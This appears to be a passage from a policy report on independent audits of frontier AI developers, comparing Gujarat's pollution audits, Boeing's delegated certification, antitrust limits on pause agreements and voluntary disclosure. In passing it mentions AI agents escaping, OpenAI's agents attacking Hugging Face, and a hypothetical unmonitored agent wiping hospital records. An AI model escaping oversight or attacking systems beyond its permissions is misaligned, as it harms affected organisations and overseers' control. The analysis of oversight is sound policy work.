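Duflo and colleagues tested a system in which clients no longer chose their auditors, a bigger change than the one Congress had declined to make.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring yearly environmental audits of plants with a high potential for pollution. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. On paper the system had strong safeguards. Gujarat already had the rotation rule that American companies avoided, since no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

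Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 plants that were subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system worked like this:

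1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
3. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
4. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
5. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat checks earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

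Even a 20% chance of a repeat check on each visit becomes a high risk over many visits. An auditor who invented the readings for ten visits, each with an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, would escape every check only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107).

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gases, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

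Higher reported pollution could mean that auditors had become more honest or that plants had become dirtier. The researchers could distinguish these explanations because they had a second measurement of the same pollutant at the same plant, taken soon after the auditor's. The gap between the two readings shows how accurate the auditor was, however much the plant polluted. To find out how much the plants actually polluted, the researchers surveyed emissions in both groups about six months after the last audits, without relying on the auditors' figures.

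They could also compare each firm's reports under the two systems, because some firms worked under both at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second). A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new system. The false reports therefore came largely from the terms on which auditors worked, and replacing a few dishonest firms would not have solved the problem.

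Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. It is partly due to a few extreme readings from plants outside the new system, and capping these lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. It threatened to close a plant or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was only slightly above the limit. Plants cleaned up if an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

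The researchers introduced the experiment's changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. Some false reporting continued, and the repeat checkers might have started colluding with auditors if the experiment had run longer than two years. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300.

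Industry in Gujarat had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the old audits, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on the reports. Yet around 70% of plants under the new system filed reports, about the same share as among the other plants. The regulator had told plants about the change by letter, without asking for volunteers, and could close those that failed to file. Plants under the new system also paid nothing for the audits. Companies may accept a stricter checker they would never have asked for if refusing is risky and somebody else pays.

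### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA has limited staff, so the law lets it delegate some of the work of approving new aircraft designs. Under a programme created in 2005, a manufacturer's own employees, known as authorised representatives, decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The FAA was supposed to stay directly involved in new or safety-critical features and leave well-understood ones to the representatives.

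Aviation regulators around the world delegate work in this way because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly argues that outside assessments can complement an AI developer's internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their systems so well. This is true, but the same people work for the company whose product they are judging.

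Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA had delegated too much of the certification work to Boeing. The FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

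In an internal Boeing survey that same month, 39% of the authorised representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found that representatives had raised important safety concerns inside Boeing but had not passed them on to the FAA, because no rule required them to. Government employees were not always independent either, since senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

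The FAA had already tried to fix the conflict of interest. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its delegation programme would not advocate for the company. It could have owed another $24 million for further failures. Both sums were small compared with Boeing's 2018 gross profit of nearly $20 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that, even after the crashes, the FAA's Boeing office was investigating continued undue pressure on people doing delegated work.

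Delegation was only part of the problem with the 737 MAX. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" as one of five main factors, along with production pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, while the delegation programme was in use, so delegation is compatible with an excellent safety record. But the House committee thought this record had made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

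Manufacturers have good reason to prefer delegation, because their own staff can keep up with the production schedule. For the same reason, delegated checks are weakest when the schedule is tight. Boeing was under pressure to compete with a new Airbus aircraft, and AI developers face similar pressure to release models before their rivals.

### An AI company that hires its own auditor

A developer that chooses, pays and can replace its auditor gives that auditor much the same incentives as the old system in Gujarat. The results might not be as bad, because Gujarat had dozens of audit firms competing on price, while there are only a few well-known AI evaluators, which would suffer if the public learned that they had approved something dangerous. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives, but they note that this has not been enough in the United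 States. Arthur Andersen's audits failed even though it was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world.

Price competition could become a problem as more firms enter the market. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a technology auditor argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The auditor has a stake in this, but prices in Gujarat support the concern. A cheap, narrow audit would satisfy the accord. If a developer paid much less than $300,000, Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for a basic audit, outsiders should ask what the auditor left out.

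AI developers could copy the Gujarat system without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund and letting an independent body draw each company's auditor from a list. Because an auditor would need months to learn how a developer works, each assignment should last several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for complex industries. Developers would probably insist on vetting the list for security risks and ties to rivals, but they should not be able to reject an auditor for being too strict.

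Suppose the auditor then examined 200 sessions of internal use to see whether a monitor had been running, and a second team rechecked 40 of them. This could work better than repeat checks on pollution, because pollution varies from day to day and a tamper-evident log stays the same. Tests of a model's capabilities would be harder to repeat. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, observes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Two careful teams might therefore reach different conclusions about the same model, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward auditors as much for matching its conclusions as for reporting honestly.

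### Evaluators at the company's offices

Like Boeing's authorised representatives, embedded evaluators can see problems early but rely on the company's cooperation. But they work for outside organisations, so a developer cannot pass them over for promotion. METR's team at Anthropic is more independent in this respect than Boeing's representatives were. Accenture's team falls between the two, because Anthropic pays Accenture.

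Boeing's representatives acted for an agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft, an advantage that the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI lack.

Developers could avoid some of the FAA's mistakes through their contracts with evaluators. A contract could require evaluators to report serious dangers to a named government office at the same time as they tell the company. It could specify which tests the evaluators must run themselves. Otherwise, evaluators who are short of time before a launch might rely more and more on the company's own results, much as the FAA handed over more tasks as the MAX neared approval. The evaluators' employers could also run an anonymous survey like Boeing's every year and publish how many staff reported feeling pressure.

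Courts and regulators sometimes require a company to accept an independent monitor after wrongdoing, which may be a better model than delegation. John Coates, who co-wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley review, spent seven years overseeing a major financial institution as a monitor for the Justice Department and a compliance consultant to the SEC. Coates (2025) told a House committee that he had managed a team of more than 25 lawyers, forensic accountants and other specialists. METR, by comparison, has six people at Anthropic. More important than the size of the team, a monitor like Coates works for an authority that can punish the company.

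### Which safeguards need a regulator

Brundage and colleagues recommend applying several protections used in finance to AI auditors, including limits on selling other services, registers of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods before people move between an auditor and its client. Developers and auditors could adopt them all by contract. The table groups the main safeguards from the three industries by what adopting them in AI would require.

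| Safeguard | What developers could do now | What would need a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on other services | Refuse to buy consulting from their auditor | Enforcing the limit on every developer |
| Central payment and fixed fees | Set up a common fund | Stopping a developer from leaving the fund |
| Random assignment | Accept an auditor drawn from a vetted list | Making a developer accept an auditor it dislikes |
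| Repeat checks | Pay a second team to recheck a sample | Taking away a dishonest auditor's right to audit |
| Executives' certification | Have the chief executive sign the safety report | Punishing a knowingly false signature |
| Delegation with a duty to report | Let evaluators report dangers directly to officials | Keeping the riskiest checks in government hands and blocking an unsafe model |

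Laws in California and Illinois include a few of the items in the last column, such as California's ban on materially false statements. Brundage and colleagues also recommend a body that would inspect the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does, but neither state has one.

A common fund would be a useful first step, but the Gujarat results suggest that honest auditors improve a company's conduct mainly when somebody acts on their findings. Amodei's proposal to regulate AI like aviation would give an agency the power to act on audit findings. The agency would also have to decide which checks to delegate to developers. Because there are so few frontier developers, it could reasonably reserve questions about the most serious dangers for its own staff, provided it could hire people able to answer them.

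## Which incentives explain acceptance and refusal

Companies accepted an outside check in most of the cases so far, though several of the checks were weak. The table compares the cases on the four questions that distinguish the standards, and lists what had happened before companies accepted or refused. For the older industries, "inside the company" means plants, processes and accounts.

| Case | Same for all? | Reaches inside the company? | Who picks and pays the checker? | What follows failure? | What came first? |
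|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Yes | Anthropic picks them and pays Accenture | Nothing | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's shared limits (proposed) | Yes | Probably | Nobody named | Nothing | Agent escapes and a training pause |
| White House accord | Same text, but companies write their own standards | Unclear | The company | Nothing | Agent escapes and bills in Congress |
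| US testing before release | Unknown, because the framework is secret | Rarely | The government | Officially nothing | In 2024, no threat; in 2026, talk of pre-clearance, then action against Anthropic |
| Illinois audit law | Same duties, but companies write their own frameworks | As far as the framework does | The company | Fine of up to $3 million | Weaker laws in two other states |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes | Disputed | The company, though the Commission can also inspect | Fine of up to 3% of turnover | The Act itself |
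| Nuclear operators (INPO) | Yes | Yes | An industry body, from members' dues | Dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator | Three Mile Island |
| Responsible Care, at first | Yes | Yes | No outside checker | Nothing in practice | Bhopal |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Yes | Yes | An international body that governments fund | Penalties under national law | Long negotiations, then a threatened loss of trade |
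| Biological weapons protocol (rejected) | Yes | Yes | An international body | Never took effect | A badly run trial visit |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes | Yes | The company's independent directors | Fines, or prison for false certification | Enron's collapse |
| Gujarat's new pollution audits | Yes | Yes | Researchers assigned them; a central fund paid | Closure of the worst polluters | A court order |
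| Aircraft certification | Yes | Yes | Boeing's own staff did much of it for the FAA | No approval to fly | Long-standing law |

A disaster or serious scare preceded about half of these cases. These events got companies to act but did not determine how strict a check they accepted. Bhopal was far deadlier than Three Mile Island, yet chemical makers assessed themselves, while nuclear operators, who faced a strong insurer and regulator, let inspectors into every plant.

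Companies threatened with a law tend to agree to something milder. Three developers signed government testing agreements just after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance, and six companies signed the accord while Congress was arguing about compulsory reviews. Basu summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The chemical makers were the only companies for which a threatened loss of trade clearly mattered, and it probably strengthened their existing support.

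Some companies accepted checks without any of these pressures. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to government testing, and Anthropic was willing to accept a yearly audit in California. Meta, by contrast, refused to sign the EU's code even though the Act behind the code already bound it and carried large fines, so a penalty can make a company obey a standard it does not endorse.

Thirteen cases are too few to separate these causes, and they are not a fair sample. An industry that had a disaster and then accepted no checks has no inspection scheme to study, so the table probably makes disasters seem more likely to lead to checks than they are.

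### A game with two companies

Suppose two rival developers must each decide whether to accept a common standard without knowing what the other will do. The invented numbers below show how much one developer values each outcome, and its rival's values are the same.

| | Rival accepts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Company accepts | 4 | 1 |
| Company refuses | 3 | 2 |

The company does best if both accept, perhaps because the public trusts the whole industry more. It does worst if it accepts alone, because it bears the cost and delay while its rival carries on. If p is the probability that the rival accepts, the company can expect:

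accepting: 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

refusing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

Accepting is at least as good as refusing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 1/2, where p is the probability a company assigns to its rival accepting. A company that thinks its rival is 70% likely to accept expects 3.1 from accepting and 2.7 from refusing. At 30%, it expects 1.9 from accepting and 2.3 from refusing. Two companies that would both prefer a common standard could therefore both refuse it because neither trusts the other to accept.

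The reward for refusing alone could rise from 3 to 5 if the company could win a large share of the market while its rival waits for an auditor. Refusing would then be worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than accepting. A promise from the rival would no longer help, because the company would do better by refusing whether or not the rival accepts.

A penalty of 2 for refusing makes accepting the better choice. The company now gets 3 if it refuses alone and 0 if both refuse, so refusing is worth 3p on average, where p is the probability that the other company accepts. Accepting is always worth 1 more. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect if companies that refused were certain to receive it. If the authorities caught only half of them, a penalty of 2 would average only 1, and the company would have no reason to prefer either choice.

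The penalty's effect also depends on when it applies. Customers can hardly punish a company for refusing an audit if every other company has refused too. If the penalty of 2 applies only when the rival accepts, the payoffs return to those in the table, and the company again accepts only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to accept. A fine applies whatever the rival does, so it works even if no company expects the others to comply.

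Anthropic's statements suggest that audits resemble the first version of the game and slowing down resembles the second. The company invited evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay from the company's Anthropic Institute saying that Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead points to the 2023 open letter that asked every lab to pause for six months. No lab did, although the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures.

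With six companies, an agreement becomes fragile. Suppose a company gets the benefit of a common standard only if all five of its rivals accept, and each of them accepts independently with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five do so is:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If each of the five rivals has a 90% chance of accepting, the chance that all five accept is about 59%, barely above the 50% that the company needs in the first game. If each rival's chance falls to 85%, the chance that all five accept is about 44%, and the company should refuse. An agreement that needed only four of the five would have a 92% chance of taking effect if each had a 90% chance of accepting, but a rival left out could then profit from everyone else's restraint.

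Real companies' decisions are linked, because the companies watch each other and the same event can push them all the same way, as the president's lunch invitation did in September. This can make agreement by all six more likely, but it can also make refusals spread. The accord may have got six signatures partly because it required so little that a company would have lost almost nothing by being the only one to sign.

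### Customers, insurers and lawsuits

A business that buys an AI agent cares whether the agent leaks data or deletes files, and may insist on an audit before signing a contract. It has much less reason to care how the developer monitors a research model that no customer will use. Customers are therefore more likely to reward checks on products than checks on internal systems.

An insurer that covers a developer's liability has reason to care about both, because it may have to pay for the damage either way. With a $500 million policy, a $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a full payout by 0.2 percentage points. But an accident that did $50 billion of damage would still cost the insurer only $500 million, the policy's limit, so it would have no financial reason to ask for the more expensive checks that might prevent the larger accident. A law that made developers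 carry insurance would therefore need to set the limit high.

A written audit can also help people sue a company. Suppose an auditor reports in March that a developer's monitor misses one session in twenty. The developer plans to fix it in September, but in June an unmonitored agent wipes a hospital's records. The hospital's lawyers can demand the report in court and argue that the developer knew about the danger. Without the audit, they would probably have to argue that it should have known, which is usually harder to prove. A company could fear a thorough auditor for this reason alone. Nuclear operators try to keep INPO's reports out of lawsuits by keeping them from the public as well.

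A compulsory audit makes this fear of liability less of a reason to refuse, because rivals can't escape the same exposure by staying ignorant. A company that fixed everything its auditor found could also use the report in its defence, while one that ignored the report would be worse off, as it should be. Shielding the reports from lawsuits would make developers more willing to accept audits but less worried about fixing the problems found, so a legislature that offered this protection should at least require the company to fix them first.

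### What investors want

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public creates incentives in both directions. Before doing so, American companies must file an S-1 that warns investors about the risks, and investors can sue over serious misstatements. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. One warning is that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

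A stock market listing makes it more expensive for a company to mislead people about safety. If Anthropic falsely told shareholders that it monitored every internal model, it could face lawsuits that a private company might avoid. But no securities regulator inspects the models. A long list of warnings may even protect the company, since investors who lose money will find it harder to claim they weren't warned.

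Investors also expect growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He reports that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. An S-1 is better evidence of a company's plans than an essay, because false statements in an S-1 have legal consequences. But lawyers write these documents to cover every risk, so the warning about rivals may be exaggerated.

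Mowshowitz also estimates that Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power and has $131 billion in hand. The rest will have to come from future revenue or new investors, and a long pause could delay both. The founders will largely keep control of the company through a special share, so outside shareholders couldn't easily replace them for being too cautious. Those shareholders could still sell, which would make it harder for the company to raise money.

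Karpf blames this kind of pressure for the dangers of the race as a whole, arguing that lightly regulated companies competing for market share and investors' money are likely to produce the worst outcomes. A common standard would not remove this pressure, but it could stop investors from rewarding a company that skipped its audits, provided they knew which company had done so.

### Secrets and staff

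Trade secrets make every kind of inspection less attractive, especially to a company that accepts it alone, because that company exposes its methods while its rivals expose nothing. An evaluator that works at several companies can compare them, but secrets could also leak through it. METR has a team at Anthropic and is examining a training run at OpenAI. Both companies will want assurance that METR's staff don't carry ideas from one to the other. The simplest way to provide it is to use separate teams, but that makes comparison harder.

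Security is a more defensible reason for companies to limit access. Someone trying to steal a model's weights could target an evaluator's account as easily as an employee's. But evaluators can answer many questions on the company's own machines without a copy of the weights, so the risk of theft is a better reason to control how they get access than to refuse it.

Employees can push developers toward acceptance. AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers, many of whom worry about safety. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's thousands of recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down almost always became more interested in the practice once they heard why. He is well placed to know, but he is describing his own recruiting success, and candidates may mention safety rather than pay out of politeness.

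Employees have less influence over a company's speed. In July 2026, high-ranking employees from several leading labs signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. If people that senior thought they could slow their own companies down, they would have had less need to ask. Staff who own shares also stand to lose money if their company falls behind. Two OpenAI employees made a much smaller request, for better monitoring, without success.

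### Developers outside the agreement

Even if all the leading American developers accepted a standard, others would be free to ignore it, including small domestic companies that the rules deliberately exempt. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics in August that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. This partly answers the charge of regulatory capture, but it also means that the leaders accept a burden that some of their rivals avoid.

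Chinese developers are a bigger worry. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* puts them only months behind American companies and says they keep up partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Some also publish their models' weights. Once other people have copies, no regulator can recall the model, and anyone can remove its safeguards. A customer who dislikes the delay or cost of an audited American model may be able to run a Chinese one instead.

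How much this matters depends on what the standard requires. If the American lead is six months, an audit that delays a release by two weeks uses up about 8% of it, and the auditor may help protect the rest by finding security holes that rivals could use to steal a model. A one-year slowdown would be twice as long as the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that developers need many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

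Governments can bring some outsiders under common standards by controlling access to their markets. The chemical weapons treaty restricts trade with countries that have not joined, and the EU's AI Act covers models sold in Europe wherever their developers are based. A Chinese company that wants European customers therefore has a reason to comply. This works less well on a developer that gives its weights away and earns its money at home. The US framework of August 2026 reportedly exempts open models, so it doesn't use market access to put pressure on such developers.

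### Could the companies simply agree among themselves?

A private agreement would be quicker than a law, but American antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but some agreements are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead explains that the classic example is an agreement among rivals to produce less, and a pact to stop training or releasing models looks a lot like that.

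Amodei knew about this problem when he published his first pacing essay on 12 September. He wrote that the government could mediate safety talks between companies, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports. Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but replied that OpenAI could start work without a new law or an antitrust exemption.

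Altman and Amodei can both be right. Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, which a company can do without any agreement with its rivals. Amodei also wanted companies to coordinate limits on the rate of progress, which requires an agreement. The antitrust problem is therefore a good reason for a company to hesitate over a joint slowdown, but it hardly justifies turning away an auditor.

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI six days after the essay. They want to represent other subscribers across the country, and they argue that the companies agreed to a slowdown that would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also cite the employees' July statement, according to Huamani.

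The plaintiffs object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between AI companies control its safety.

The case looks difficult to win because courts generally want evidence of an actual agreement. Publicly praising a proposal is not agreeing to carry it out, and the companies were still releasing stronger models in November. But the lawsuit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Winning plaintiffs collect three times their losses, so if a jury valued the harm at $10 each for 20 million subscribers, the companies would owe $600 million. Given that risk, a cautious company lawyer might advise executives to stop replying to each other's essays.

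Safety may not be an adequate defence to an antitrust claim. Felstead cites *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mainly on people who aren't their customers. But a developer would have to risk years in court to find out whether the defence would succeed.

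The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models.

| Who decides that a developer must pause? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| The developer, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
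| An auditor that every developer has hired under a separate contract | Easier to defend than a pact, though one company's failed test still stops its rivals' work |
| The developers, under a formal pact | High, because a court could find it illegal per se |
| A law | The problem largely disappears |

The details that make a pact work also make it easier to challenge under antitrust law. Companies would need a written commitment, a duty to notify each other, a way to verify compliance and a punishment for cheating. A plaintiff's lawyer could use each of these as evidence of an agreement among competitors.

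A law avoids the antitrust difficulty because each company is obeying the government. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a certain threshold, they might all stop on the same day without having conspired. Companies may also lobby for such a law together, since American courts generally protect joint requests to the government. Legislators answer to voters and can take evidence from customers and small rivals, whereas a private pact reflects only the interests of the companies that sign it. But if the law let the companies choose the threshold in a private meeting, they would again be making an agreement among themselves. The accord has something like this weakness, because its signers promised to meet regularly to set standards, and the president's signature doesn't exempt them from the Sherman Act.

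### The exemption and its critics

Federal officials criticized the request for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the bid "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 described the exemption the companies sought as broad, although Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

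The two requests are compatible, though Ferguson's suspicion is understandable. A company that expects Congress to take years might want both a law and permission to talk in the meantime. The idea also had some support in Congress. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, before further negotiations, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

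In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether rivals who slow down or coordinate new releases for safety need special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wrote that industries have long set anticompetitive standards and called them safety measures. Another thought that a standard-setting organisation could work within existing law. A third objected to letting agencies trade competition against safety at all, saying this was certainly beyond their expertise and possibly beyond their powers. At least one was open to an exemption, and another preferred that the government regulate AI directly. The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't say how many there were, so their arguments are useful but don't reliably show what antitrust lawyers in general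 think.

Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. A letter approving common audits would be valuable, but it would not bind states or private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who sued in September. The Justice Department and the FTC were also rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to include clear "safe harbors" for work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

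The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a distinction that the agencies could adopt. It wanted a safe harbour for shared evaluation, open standards and warnings about misuse, but thought that exchanging plans for future prices, output and innovation should remain "highly suspect" (a16z, 2026). The firm invests in start-ups that compete with the big developers, so it has its own reasons to want those developers to keep racing, but the distinction is still sensible. Six companies could agree on what an audit report must contain without telling each other what they plan to release next year. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

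### Will the best companies force the others to follow?

AI developers may be able to reach a common standard without a law or a pact. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how voluntary disclosure can spread through a market until almost everyone has to disclose.

Suppose five developers have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. Each knows its own score and can prove it, but the public knows only that the average is 60. The best developer publishes its score so that people stop treating it as average. The average of the four silent developers is now 50, so the one with 80 publishes too. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes, and then the one with 40 does. The public can work out that the last silent developer has 20. Nobody forced any of them to disclose, but the public came to treat silence as a sign of a low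 score.

The process stops early if disclosure hurts developers enough. Suppose a developer that publishes loses the equivalent of 25 points because rivals learn some of its methods. The developer with 100 still gains, since it keeps 75 and would get 60 by staying silent. The developer with 80 gains slightly, keeping 55 instead of 50. But the developer with 60 would keep only 35, less than the average of 40 for the three that haven't published. It stays silent, and so do the two below it, so the public still can't tell the mediocre developer from the dangerous one.

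Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a similar process. He says it works best for the leading company, which has more pull on the others, but admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Several events in 2026 fit the theory. OpenAI's report on Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records and publish three incidents. OpenAI started an embedded pilot after Anthropic had promised one, and Anthropic published its loss curve four days after OpenAI had asked for limits based on that measure. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic also revealed a training delay in November. This was about two months after OpenAI's pause.

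But OpenAI's pilot was narrower than Anthropic's, and the companies measured loss on different code. In the theory, everyone publishes the same kind of score, but here each company chose the form of its disclosure. As a result, people could not rank the two companies that disclosed results, and they learned even less about those that did not.

The 2023 White House commitments are a harder test of the theory. By the end of 2024, eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point for protecting model weights. Under the theory, the public should have assumed the worst about those eleven and bought from others. But a company might have stayed silent because its security was poor or because it did not want to help thieves, so the public had little reason to treat silence as an admission.

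The theory also assumes that companies know their own scores. OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing when staff first saw them on the internet, and Anthropic overlooked an intrusion for about three months. A company can't disclose a failure it hasn't noticed, and if it would have to publish whatever it found, it has a reason to search less thoroughly.

Voluntary disclosure is therefore most likely to work for facts that are easy to publish and compare, and that matter to customers or recruits. These include whether a company has an outside auditor and whether that auditor may publish without the company's permission, but not the state of the company's internal monitoring. Legislators could make silence easier to interpret by requiring every developer to respond to the same short list of questions and mark any answer it withholds, with an auditor confirming the reason.
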